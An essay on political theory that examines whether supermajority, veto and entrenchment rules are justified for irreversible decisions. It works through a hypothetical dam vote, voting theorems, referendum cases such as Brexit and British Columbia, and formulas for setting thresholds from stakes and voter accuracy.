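# Supermajorities, vetoes and entrenchment for irreversible decisions

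## What do supermajority, veto and entrenchment rules do, and when is a decision irreversible?

Legislatures, courts and clubs mostly decide by simple majority, under which the option with more votes than its rival wins. For some questions they adopt more demanding rules. Under a supermajority rule, a proposal passes only with a stated share of votes above one half, such as three fifths or two thirds. A veto lets one named person, group or state stop a proposal however the others vote. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. In *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg traces these rules back to medieval papal elections and finds that nearly every modern constitution relies on them for its adoption and amendment.

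Supermajority, veto and entrenchment rules are usually defended on the grounds that they keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect minorities. Another defence concerns irreversible decisions, whose effects people cannot undo, or can undo only at prohibitive cost or after a very long time. The most extreme case is existential loss, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A vote of 51 to 49 can seem too narrow to justify risking such a loss. Whether this argument holds depends on what the rules do and on what "irreversible" means, which is less clear than it seems.

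### One dam, five rules

Suppose all 100 members of an assembly vote on whether to build a dam. It would protect the towns downstream from floods, but it would submerge a valley whose river is the only home of a species of fish. If no proposal passes, nobody builds the dam.

| Rule | Who can get the dam built | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Any 51 members | Any 50 members |
| Two-thirds threshold | Any 67 members | Any 34 members |
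| Simple majority, plus a veto for the valley's mayor | Any 51 members, if the mayor consents | Any 50 members, or the mayor alone |
| Simple majority, plus a one-third right to demand delay | Any 51 members, after the delay if 34 demand one | Any 50 members; 34 can only postpone it |
| Entrenched ban on dams, which 67 votes can lift | Any 67 members, who must lift the ban first | Any 34 members |

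In a body of 100 members, the threshold q is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass. If b members vote no, at most 100 − b can vote yes, so the proposal fails if 100 − b is less than q. The smallest group that can block a proposal, called the blocking minority, therefore has 101 − q members. Raising the threshold by one vote shrinks the blocking minority by one member. It takes 50 members to block a proposal that needs 51 votes, 34 if it needs 67, 11 if it needs 90, and one if it needs all 100.

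Schwartzberg describes a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly. The government set a 60 percent threshold, and the proposal failed with 57.7 percent of the vote, despite winning majorities in 77 of 79 districts. Some 42 percent of the voters had kept the old system in place. Results like this underlie Schwartzberg's objection that supermajority rules give some citizens' judgments more weight than others'.

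Under a unanimity rule, where the threshold is 100, any member can block a decision. The mayor's veto gives that power to one person and leaves everyone else under simple majority, so its effects depend almost entirely on who holds it. Some constitutions let another body override the veto. If 67 members can override the mayor, the mayor needs 34 members as allies to prevent it, so the veto lets the mayor impose a two-thirds rule at will.

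The right to demand delay is a submajority rule, which lets a minority of fixed size trigger a step. Here it takes 34 members, the same number that can block the dam under a two-thirds threshold, but they can only delay it for, say, two years, after which 51 members can approve it. Denmark has a similar rule. Its constitution, as reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, gives one third of the members of parliament three weekdays after a bill passes to demand a referendum. With some exceptions, the bill cannot receive royal assent until the referendum has taken place.

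Submajority rules let a minority set something in motion, but the majority can often reverse it. In *Submajority Rules*, Vermeule (2005) suggests keeping these rules for steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public. Delay is also partly irreversible, since a later majority can't recover two years that have already passed.

The entrenched ban produces the same vote counts as the two-thirds threshold, but the decision was made by an earlier assembly, some of whose members may be dead, and it may have passed by 51 votes. Entrenchment also varies in strength. According to the political theorist Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), amending Germany's Basic Law requires two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. The law's "eternity clause" puts certain principles beyond amendment, and most German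 jurists hold that the clause itself cannot be amended either.

### A majority of what?

The table assumes that everybody votes. Real assemblies have absentees, so a two-thirds rule must specify what the two thirds is a share of. In an example from Vermeule's *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), changing this base matters more than raising the required share. An assembly has 100 members, of whom 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. If only votes cast count, the measure passes by simple majority and even under a two-thirds rule, because 40 is two thirds of 60. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the measure falls 11 votes short.

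When the base is the whole membership, an absent member has the same effect as an opponent. The blocking minority of 101 − q then includes everyone who fails to vote yes, so members can help defeat a measure without opposing it in public. The choice of base decided the US Senate's vote on the Twelfth Amendment. Vermeule reports that 22 of the 34 senators voted in favour, ten voted against and two were not recorded. Two thirds of the 32 who voted is 22, rounded up, but two thirds of all 34 is 23, so the amendment would have failed if the broader base had prevailed.

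### Somebody chooses the default

The default is whatever happens if no proposal passes. Simple majority rule favours the default only when the votes tie. A two-thirds threshold also favours it when a majority supports change but falls short of two-thirds, so the dam proposal fails with anywhere from 51 to 66 votes out of 100.

The default can also be reversed. Suppose a river agency already has the authority to build a dam, and will build it unless 67 of the assembly's 100 members vote to stop it. Sixty members oppose the dam, so they are seven votes short and construction begins. If the same two-thirds rule had applied to approving the dam instead, it would have failed with 40 votes. The people who decided whether building or stopping needs permission had more influence on the result than the people who chose the threshold. The drafters of a constitution might set this default, or only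 the committee that words the motion. The default they choose isn't necessarily safe, and it doesn't necessarily keep things as they are.

A symmetric supermajority rule might require 67 of 100 votes to build a dam and 67 to abandon the plan. Vermeule notes that such rules do not privilege the status quo, but that they create ties even when the vote is far from evenly split. If the vote is 60 to 40, neither side wins. The assembly still needs a default, because the river will either have a dam or not.

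### Repealing the law does not drain the valley

If the dam passes and the assembly repeals the law ten years later by 90 votes to ten, the valley will still be under water and the fish will still be gone. Andrae distinguishes revising a norm from reversing its consequences, and points out that neither guarantees the other. An entrenched ban on dams is the opposite case. It may be almost impossible to revise, but it leaves the valley as it was, so the assembly could build a dam as soon as the ban was lifted.

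Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's line that in a democracy nothing is decided definitively, and argues that it means something only if people can both change a law and undo its effects. That seems right. Later majorities can change the dam law as they like, but they can do very little about the lake, so a voting rule can protect the valley only if it takes effect before the valley is flooded.

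### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

Taken literally, every act is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an afternoon spent playing tennis, which can never be spent working instead. So a claim that something is irreversible needs to specify what people would want to restore, and by when. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that make substantial use of these terms and found that only about a quarter define them.

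A change is strictly irreversible if no amount of money or time can undo it. Buhr and colleagues call this the categorical sense, and their standard example is extinction. Andrae is more hesitant about extinct species, because someone might one day revive them artificially. Andrae's clearest example is nuclear waste, which will need safe storage for some ten thousand years even if a country gives up nuclear power tomorrow. The doubt about extinction hardly applies to humans, because none would remain to attempt a revival.

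Practical irreversibility is a matter of degree. The assembly could demolish the dam, clear the silt and replant the slopes, but this would take decades and enormous expense. Sunstein treats it as a continuum, where the useful question is how much reversal would cost. The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, measures it by how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them and how well something else can replace what was lost. That last measure depends on what people valued. Andrae counts a faithful reconstruction of a demolished railway station as nearly as good as the original. Few people who care about a species of tiger would accept a replacement for it, so Sunstein treats the loss of something unique as a separate conception of irreversibility, which a price does not measure.

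Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend entirely on the time horizon. Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, which Buhr and colleagues reprint, a change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If a valley would take 300 years to recover from damage, the damage is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one. An assembly that reserves a special rule for irreversible projects therefore has to make a political choice about how many years to write into the rule.

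A decision can also be politically irreversible, meaning that the people who could reverse it have lost the power to do so, even if reversal would be physically easy. In March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, even laws that contradicted the constitution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority. Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* gives the vote as 444 to 94, with the Nazi party's armed branches surrounding the building. The 81 Communist members were under arrest, in hiding or in exile. If they had all voted no, the Act would still have had 72 percent, because the parties of the centre voted for it. The Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)* reports that the Reichstag adopted only seven laws after that, while the government enacted 986. Repeal formally needed only another vote, but the regime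 had removed the members who might have called for one, and the arrangement ended only with military defeat in 1945.

If rulers could reverse a decision but never will, the result for everyone outside the ruling group is much the same as if it were irreversible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term effects of advanced AI, argues that the central cases of "lock-in" include societies with such rulers. It warns that future AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, so that deaths, revolts and accidents would no longer end such arrangements as they have in the past.

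### Permanence can be harmless, and refusal can be permanent

A decision can be irreversible without being bad. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody wants a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one serious. By the same reasoning, it should make a benefit more valuable. If the dam ends floods that used to kill people, its permanence is an advantage.

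Refusing to act can be irreversible too. Sunstein's main example is climate policy. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and some stay in the air for centuries, so waiting has lasting effects. But a country also can't recover the capital it spends on cutting emissions, and a switch to nuclear power may create permanent hazards. Sunstein concludes that the losses from climate change justify the investment. Since both choices have irreversible effects, that conclusion depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side.

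The assembly can therefore go wrong in two ways. A false approval passes a proposal that should have failed, and a false rejection stops one that should have passed. The fish are extinct after a false approval, whereas the members can usually vote again the next year after a false rejection. This difference is the main reason people consider giving the 34 more power than the 66. But a false rejection can also cause irreversible harm, because a second vote can't bring back the people who drown downstream if the river floods in the spring.

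## Does majority rule lose its justification when a decision cannot be undone?

In a 100-member assembly, a two-thirds threshold lets 34 members stop a dam that 66 want. Anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain why the smaller group should prevail, despite two theorems that support majority rule. The main reply starts from what the losers can still do after the vote, which neither theorem covers.

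### Two theorems in favour of simple majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, if only a tie, whatever the votes are.
- It makes no difference who casts which vote (anonymity).
- The rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the outcome switches too (neutrality).
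- If an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof can be sketched with 100 voters. By anonymity, only the totals matter. Suppose the vote is 50 to 50. If every voter switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the outcome must too. But neutrality requires the outcome to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one voter then moves from no to yes, positive responsiveness means that yes must win, and it must still win with any larger total. The same reasoning applies to no, so the rule must be simple majority rule.

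A supermajority rule violates neutrality. Under the two-thirds threshold, a vote of 60 to 40 for the dam fails, and the dam is not built. If all 100 members switch sides, the vote is 40 to 60 and the dam is still not built. The rule is still anonymous, because each ballot counts the same whoever casts it. The symmetric rule, which needs 67 votes either way, is neutral but violates positive responsiveness, because 60 to 40 is a tie and remains one when a member switches to make it 61 to 39.

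Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a breach of neutrality proves only that the favoured option needs a justification. People who know they tend to overeat, for example, have a good reason to put extra hurdles between themselves and the fridge. This argument seems right, though whoever wants the threshold must still justify it.

The second theorem concerns someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side they will be on. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed that simple majority rule gives such a person the lowest chance of voting for a proposal that fails or against one that passes. Suppose 60 members want the dam, and you are equally likely to be any of the 100. Your chance of being on the losing side is 40 percent if the dam goes ahead and 60 percent if it doesn't. A two-thirds rule blocks the dam whenever 51 to 66 members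 support it, which puts more members on the losing side than building it would.

This result assumes that building an unwanted dam is exactly as bad as failing to build a wanted one. That assumption is most likely to fail when a decision is irreversible, and the best threshold then depends on the size of each loss. Both theorems also assume that the assembly votes only once.

### Why losers accept defeat

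Suppose the assembly votes 51 to 49 to raise the price of fishing licences. The 49 think this is a mistake, but they pay, partly because they can campaign, win over two members and bring the old price back. Now suppose the same 51 vote to flood a valley. The 49 can campaign again and may win, but repealing the law would not restore the valley. They no longer have the reason they had for accepting the licence fee, so the 51 owe them a different one.

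This reversibility argument removes only one reason for accepting defeat. Others remain, such as having had an equal say, or the need to settle the matter without a fight. The argument also slightly overstates how easily losers can reverse decisions in ordinary politics. A group that always loses never had much chance of reversing the licence fee either, so permanent minorities lack this reason for accepting defeat even when a decision can be undone.

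People who lose a vote and cannot reverse the decision may prefer to leave. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, calls it the basic precondition of majority rule that overruled minorities accept decisions instead of leaving the voting unit. This precondition is harder to meet in the European Union, because a minority there may be a majority in its own country. Leaving is also a poor remedy for irreversible losses, since the people of the valley would still lose it if they moved, and nobody can escape an existential loss by moving.

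### Missiles, reactors and 51 percent

The argument became politically important in West Germany in the early 1980s, when protest movements opposed nuclear power and the deployment of new American missiles. In *Politik aus der Basis*, the introduction to a 1984 book on the limits of majority democracy, Guggenberger and Offe (1983) started from the premise that majority decisions are always open to revision, which is why they can hold together people who continue to disagree. In their view, an electoral majority grants a mandate limited in subject and time, and nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the votes.

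They took a second argument from John Locke. A majority may bind the rest only in a community that everyone has agreed to belong to. If part of the population believes that a decision endangers its survival, security, freedom, happiness or living conditions, that agreement breaks down, and appealing to the majority no longer persuades anyone. In the same book, Spaemann (1984) asked what responsibility a state bears for the side effects of nuclear fission and genetic manipulation. His essay, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik*, was first printed in 1979.

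A decision can attack a fundamental interest and still be reversible. A curfew does so, for example, but the next government can lift it. A list of fundamental interests that includes happiness covers much more than irreversible decisions, and on Guggenberger and Offe's wording the minority only has to *believe* it is affected, which almost any determined minority could claim.

The legal scholar Reinhold Zippelius argued in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie* (1987) that a community most needs a binding decision by an orderly procedure when existence is at stake, since people seldom start civil wars over minor matters. The only alternative he sees to majority decision is letting a minority decide because it claims superior insight, and rival minorities can make the same claim.

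This is a strong reply to protesters who asserted a right to disobey. It is a much weaker objection to a threshold that a constitution sets in advance, because that is an orderly procedure too. Zippelius's own defence of majority rule also describes democracy as trial and error, in which decisions can be revised and the minority may later become the majority. Trial and error doesn't work if one error could prevent any further trials. But a higher threshold still raises the question of who decides, because somebody has to rule on whether a given project is irreversible enough to require it. Members who expect to lose an ordinary vote have a strong incentive to insist that it is.

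Some writers have considered measures stronger than supermajority thresholds. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether averting a catastrophe might require suspending democratic institutions in favour of a benevolent tyrant. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020), an article on conflicts over sustainability, warns that any such centralism has its own problems of legitimacy. It turns instead to an ethics of prudence to judge when an occasional suspension of the majority principle might be justifiable. A supermajority requirement is much milder than either measure because it leaves the decision with the assembly.

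### Referendums and Brexit

In *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023) apply the argument to binding referendums on constitutional questions. Elections recur on a timetable, so voters can punish broken promises, but no timetable guarantees another referendum. After an election, parties may also form a coalition or control different chambers, whereas a referendum leaves the losing side with no share of the result. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has asked what we offer the losers when a court splits five to four, and Qvortrup and Trueblood ask the same about referendums. They answer that a supermajority shows broad agreement, which gives the losers a reason to support an outcome they voted against.

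"Irreversible" has a weaker meaning here than in the case of the dam. Qvortrup and Trueblood use it for results that stand for the medium to long term. Britain voted in 1975 to stay in the European Community and in 2016 to leave the European Union, so voters can revisit even a decision that large. Secession is harder to reverse, and they mention it as a case where a vote may irreversibly create a new political community. On the whole, though, the reversibility argument supports a high threshold for flooding valleys better than for most referendums.

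Brexit is still the case most people think of. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, whom Qvortrup and Trueblood cite, called it "lunacy" in 2016 that Britain could leave on the votes of 36 percent of those eligible, with no special majority. The share was that low because many people did not vote and those who did split narrowly. A 50 percent turnout requirement would have made no difference, because well over half the electorate voted. Requiring 60 percent of the vote to leave would have kept Britain in the Union against the wishes of most of those who voted.

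Qvortrup and Trueblood think a special majority might have made a vote to leave more authoritative and spared the country years of wrangling, though they admit nobody can know. Whether it would have been the better rule also depends on what voters could have learned by waiting, which economists have tried to model.

### Equal votes, unequal options

The political theorist Albert Weale holds that democracy implies political equality, which in turn implies majority rule, because majority rule is impartial between people and between options. Waldron similarly thinks that giving every vote the same potential to be decisive shows respect for persons. The two-thirds threshold for the dam illustrates what they object to, since it gives one opponent roughly the weight of two supporters, and members know which side they are on even though the rule doesn't name anyone.

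Qvortrup and Trueblood answer that this idea of equality is too narrow. Following the political philosopher Charles Beitz, they care about people's equal standing in the community, which equal votes can undermine. In their example, 51 percent of a country speaks one language and 49 percent another, and it would be odd to call it impartial when a referendum abolishes the smaller group's language rights by 51 to 49.

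The example is a good one, but it supports requiring the smaller group's own agreement rather than a supermajority. A 60 percent threshold protects the smaller group only because that group is so large. If its speakers made up 20 percent of the country, the other 80 percent could outvote them even under a three-quarters rule. Qvortrup and Trueblood do recommend majorities across communities in deeply divided societies.

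A more direct answer to Weale is that impartiality between options makes sense if they are alike in the ways that matter, and here they are not. Next year's assembly can still flood a valley that this year's leaves dry, but it cannot reverse a decision to flood it. Treating the two options equally today therefore gives later voters less say than present ones, which is a reason to favour the dry valley regardless of who wants it. Democracies have never decided everything by majority, as Bobbio notes in *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1981), so the objection that they must do so carries little weight.

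### Why 60 percent and not 70?

Schwartzberg's objection about arbitrariness is harder to answer. Arguments for supermajorities support some threshold above one half, but they don't show why it should be two thirds rather than three fifths or three quarters. If an indigenous group wins 62 percent support for official recognition of its language but the rule requires two thirds, the group can fairly ask why the threshold isn't 60 percent.

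Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that the right number depends on context, and that a rule should be judged by whether it secures equal standing for the groups concerned. This concedes most of the objection. Many legal thresholds, such as the voting age, could have been set slightly differently, and they are tolerable because some threshold is better than none. Simple majority rule, however, has a natural threshold at the tie, as May's proof shows, and people who pick another number can often guess whom it will help. The reversibility argument doesn't solve this problem, because it implies that the majority owes the losers something extra but not how much. A number would have to be based on the stakes or the chance of error.

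### Thresholds protect those who like things as they are

Supermajority rules protect a minority only if it prefers the default. A two-thirds threshold lets the 34 voters who want to save the valley do so, but a minority downstream that wants flood protection needs 67 votes instead of 51. In the US Senate, where ending debate on a bill takes a supermajority, opponents of civil rights used that rule for decades against the minority that most needed new laws.

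Some voting theorists conclude that simple majority rule best protects the worst-off, because the worst position for any voter is to be stuck with an outcome that no available coalition can overturn. Raising the threshold requires a larger coalition to overturn an outcome, so the number of outcomes that can trap somebody grows, or at best stays the same. Under simple majority rule, an excluded group can tempt a few members away from the winning side and start again.

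This reasoning assumes that a large enough coalition can overturn any outcome, but no coalition of any size can reverse the loss of a species. The argument is a good one for keeping licence fees under simple majority rule, but it does little to reassure the people of the valley. It applies fully to the opposite danger, that a high threshold will trap people in a bad default.

Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, criticises a related defence of supermajorities by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. Gaus argues that because coercion always needs a special justification, passing an unjustified law is worse than failing to pass a justified one, so legislation should face extra hurdles. Ganghof replies that legislative design should start from equality and that any departure needs a conclusive justification, whereas reasonable people dispute the one Gaus offers.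 One problem with it is that existing laws also coerce people. A bill to cut a tax rate from 80 percent to 20 would face Gaus's hurdle even though it would probably reduce coercion. Ganghof adds that a further hurdle may be unnecessary, because reform already has to overcome the effort of negotiating it and a well-documented status-quo bias, which leads some people to oppose changes they consider improvements.

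Ganghof describes a "temporally neutral" veto, without recommending it, to bring out the inconsistency. If 35 percent of members may block a new coercive law, then 35 percent should also be able to repeal an old one. The reversibility argument can pass a version of this test, but only if the higher threshold applies to the irreversible option even when that option is the default, a condition its supporters don't always adopt. If a river agency already has permission to flood the valley, 34 members should be able to withdraw it. Somebody who wants to require 67 votes for new dams but would leave old permits in force is mainly defending the existing order rather than guarding against irreversibility.

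Ganghof's conclusion also allows for exceptions under special conditions, such as the presence of structural minorities. In another work, *Politische Gleichheit und echte Mehrheitsdemokratie*, Ganghof defends combining simple majority rule in the legislature with proportional elections, so that the majority in the chamber matches a majority of voters.

### Do high thresholds block everything?

In its 2007 code on referendums, which Qvortrup and Trueblood cite in a 2018 version, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advised against requiring a minimum turnout because that groups abstainers with people who vote no. It also advised against requiring approval by a minimum share of registered voters, because a proposal could then win a majority of the votes cast and still fail, creating a difficult political situation. The Commission did not mention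 a supermajority of votes cast in either recommendation, but its second objection also applies to one.

Qvortrup and Trueblood reject both points. They argue that abstention has a political meaning of its own, as when almost 99 percent of the nationalist community boycotted Northern Ireland's 1973 referendum, and they consider a minimum turnout always defensible. But the Commission's first worry has a practical side, because a minimum turnout can give opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose that the law requires a turnout of 50 percent, and that out of 100 eligible voters 45 vote yes and 10 vote no. The proposal passes. If the 10 opponents stay at home, turnout drops to 45 percent and the proposal fails.

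At first sight, the record suggests that special majorities do not make change impossible. Swiss constitutional changes need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine of them because of this double majority. Australia has a similar rule for its states, and people often blame it for the failure of 19 of the 24 proposals put to voters after 1945. Qvortrup and Trueblood trace two of those failures to the rule, both on holding elections for the two houses of parliament at the same time. Two proposals of 1946, on the marketing of farm products and on industrial employment, also won a narrow national majority but failed because too few states agreed. Most of the 19 failed proposals, though, did not win a national majority.

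A double majority differs from a supermajority, as Qvortrup and Trueblood acknowledge in a footnote. A Swiss proposal can pass with 50.1 percent of the vote if its support is spread widely enough. We therefore can't infer from the nine failures how many proposals a 60 percent threshold would have stopped. Such counts also miss every proposal that its supporters dropped or weakened because they expected to lose.

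Actual supermajority thresholds have a shorter and less encouraging record. In British Columbia, 57.7 percent voted for electoral reform, short of the required 60. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum needed 55 percent, on a turnout above 50, and passed with about 55.5. Independence therefore depended on about half a percentage point. People complain of such narrow margins under simple majority rule, but they can occur at a higher threshold too. Both sides in Montenegro did at least know the threshold beforehand. Qvortrup and Trueblood think the worst case is a dispute after the vote about what counts as a majority, and they point to Canada's long quarrel over what majority Quebec would need to secede.

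### A supermajority, or only a second vote?

The losers' complaint is that they can no longer win later and undo the decision. A supermajority requirement leaves fewer people with this complaint and makes later regret less likely, but it does not give the losers that chance back. If the dam passes by 67 to 33, the 33 are as powerless to restore the valley as 49 would have been. But 17 members would have to change their minds to eliminate the majority for the dam, compared with one after a vote of 51 to 49.

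Delay followed by a second vote meets the complaint more directly. If the assembly must approve the dam twice, with an election in between, opponents have a chance to become the majority before the valley is flooded. Denmark's referendum rule works somewhat like this. A third of parliament can force a referendum on a bill, and the public can then reject it by a majority of votes if that majority is at least 30 percent of the electorate. The parliamentary minority can therefore have the bill reconsidered but can't block it alone. Such rules still favour the default, since the dam's supporters must win twice and its opponents only once. But a lasting majority will get its way, whereas under a two-thirds threshold it may not.

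On its own, the reversibility argument supports delay and a second vote more than it supports a supermajority. The exception is a permanent minority, which gains very little from a second vote. A two-thirds threshold also does very little for that minority if it is smaller than a third. Justifying a supermajority for irreversible decisions requires a further premise, for instance that the loss would be far larger than the gain, or that majorities are especially likely to misjudge this kind of risk.

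Existential loss strengthens the objection to deciding irreversible matters by majority rule and extends it beyond the losing voters. The winners would also lose the chance to reconsider, and people not yet born would never have had a vote, which a higher voting threshold would not give them. Whether a living majority may bind later majorities on behalf of the unborn is a separate problem.

The argument also works only if one of the options leaves the other open. If people may drown while the assembly waits for its second vote, both sides can object that the other's choice could do irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone is no reason to let the 34 prevail over the 66.

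## How should the threshold rise when the possible loss exceeds the possible gain?

The further premise could be the size of the loss. How it affects the threshold depends on why the members disagree. They may want different things, because a dam would benefit the towns downstream but destroy homes in the valley. The vote then shows how many members stand to gain and how many to lose. Or they may all want the dam only if it is safe, and disagree about whether it will hold, in which case their votes are evidence about its safety. Even when a single ballot settles the matter, these two cases lead to very different thresholds.

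### The price of agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what proposals will come up. They weighed two costs. The first is external costs, the losses a person expects from other people's decisions. For example, if any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, residents would have their own streets repaired too often and everybody would pay. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they are zero under unanimity because anyone can block a harmful decision.

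Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. If a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100 and one member demands too much for their support, its backers can turn to someone else. If it needs all 100, every member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best threshold has the lowest sum of decision costs and external costs, which are the losses people expect from decisions made by others. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that threshold should usually be one half.

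*The Calculus of Consent*, by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, argues that for most public services a person would accept some unwelcome decisions to save the time and effort of reaching agreement. For decisions that could do severe damage, such as confiscating property, it argues that a rational person would insist on something close to unanimity. This supports a higher threshold for flooding a valley than for raising a licence fee, but it doesn't establish what either threshold should be.

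Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, replied with a different standard, by which unanimity blocks many worthwhile projects. According to Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, Guttman judges voting rules by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. A project meets it if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. If 99 members would each gain €1,000 from a dam and one would lose €100, the dam is worthwhile by this standard, but under unanimity the member who loses can block it.

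Buchanan and Tullock were aware of this problem. They counted bargains that people never strike among decision costs, and in *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the book, they argued that unanimity would be the rational rule if those costs were negligible. The 99 could then pay the one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether losers must actually receive compensation. This matters a good deal for irreversible losses, because some losers would not accept any payment.

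Simulations by Dougherty and colleagues suggest that people can get most of the protection of unanimity from a much lower threshold. In one simulation, 100 people voted on a single proposal. One group tended to gain from it, another to lose, and a third to do neither. A typical voter's expected losses fell to roughly zero once the threshold passed 55 votes, largely because proposals with evenly divided support almost never received that many. In another case, high thresholds stopped proposals that would have benefited everybody, because one group consistently misjudged its own interests.

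Some experimental evidence also counts against unanimity. In *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* (Glassmann and Sauermann, 2012), 288 participants decided in groups of three how much of a shared fund to put into a project that also benefited three other groups. If all four groups had contributed everything, they would have doubled their money. Groups that decided by majority contributed more on average, and so earned more, than groups that needed unanimity. But the three members of a group always received the same payment, so the experiment could not test the main benefit of unanimity, which is that it stops a majority from profiting at a minority's expense.

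### A number from gains and losses

Suppose that each winner gains G from the dam, each loser loses L, and winners vote for the dam while losers vote against it. If a share s of the members win, the average gain per member is sG − (1 − s)L. This is positive when s is greater than L/(G + L), so the assembly should approve the dam only if more than that share of members vote for it.

| Loss to each loser | Share of winners at which the dam breaks even |
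|---|---|
| One third of G | 25% |
| G | 50% |
| 2G | 66.7% |
| 3G | 75% |
| 9G | 90% |

If each loser's loss (L) is three times each winner's gain (G), for example, 75 winners gain 75G in total and 25 losers lose 25 × 3G, which is also 75G. The dam breaks even at that point, and one more winner would make it worthwhile.

Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, calculated how much benefit voters lose when a threshold is too high. In their example, nine voters are each equally likely to gain or lose from a project, and gains and losses are equally large on average. Simple majority rule then gives each voter an expected benefit 70 times as large as unanimity does, because only one project in 512 wins all nine votes. By the same formula, a threshold of six votes gives 56 times as much as unanimity, so a two-thirds rule loses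 only a fifth of the benefit of simple majority rule. If losses are three times as large as gains, the best threshold becomes seven of the nine, and simple majority rule would leave the voters worse off than approving nothing.

The formula partly answers Schwartzberg's complaint that supermajority thresholds are arbitrary. A two-thirds rule makes sense if each loser loses twice as much as each winner gains. But members will disagree about G and L, and a constitution has to set the threshold before anyone knows them for a particular project. The formula can also set a threshold below one half. If a flood wall would save its supporters from ruin, and each opponent would lose a third as much as each supporter gains, 26 votes out of 100 should be enough to build it. Anyone who uses the formula to justify a supermajority for dangerous projects also has to accept minority approval in cases like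 this.

A more basic objection is that the formula adds up different people's gains and losses. As Glassmann and Sauermann explain, Buchanan and Tullock thought it impossible to compare gains and losses between people. Someone who is equally likely to be any member doesn't need to make that comparison, because G and L are then two possible outcomes for the same person. But the people of the valley have no reason to think this way once they know where they live.

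The formula also works only if votes show who gains, and vote trading can hide this. If the dam's supporters won over ten indifferent members by promising them a new road, the 70 yes votes would include ten people who gain nothing from the dam itself. In simulations by Charroin and Vanberg, enough trading of this kind reversed the ranking, so that unanimity produced larger benefits than simple majority rule. In their laboratory experiment, people were less likely to make deals that harmed others, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

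### When everyone wants a safe dam

Now suppose that every member would benefit from a safe dam and suffer if it burst. Each has studied the plans and has a 60 percent chance of judging them correctly, independently of the others. A yes vote is then 1.5 times as likely if the dam is safe as if it is unsafe (60/40), and a no vote is equally strong evidence that it is unsafe. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the lead, yes votes minus no votes, matters. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on criminal courts, gives the general formula. If k of n voters say yes and each is right with probability p, the vote multiplies the odds that the dam is safe by p/(1 − p) raised to the power 2k − n, which is the lead.

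Suppose wrongly approving the dam does 99 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The assembly should then approve the dam only if the odds that it is safe are better than 99 to one. If the odds were even before the vote, 1.5 raised to the power of the lead has to exceed 99. A lead of 11 votes gives odds of about 86 to one, and a lead of 12 gives about 130 to one. If the number of voters is odd, the lead is odd too, so the yes side needs a lead of 13.

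| Voters | Yes votes needed | Share | Chance that a safe dam passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 101 | 57 | 56% | About 80% |
| 1,001 | 507 | 51% | Almost 100% |

To meet this standard, a committee of 15 has to be nearly unanimous, so it rejects almost every safe dam. An assembly of 101 can meet it with 56 percent of the vote. A fixed two-thirds rule would be too lax for the committee, because a vote of ten to five gives odds of less than eight to one that the dam is safe. In the assembly, the same rule would require 68 votes, which gives odds of almost 1.5 million to one.

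The stakes have little effect on the threshold. If a false approval were 99 *million* times as bad as a false rejection, 74 votes out of 101 would still be enough. The voters' accuracy matters much more. If each were right only 51 percent of the time, even a unanimous vote would not justify approval at the original ratio of 99 to one.

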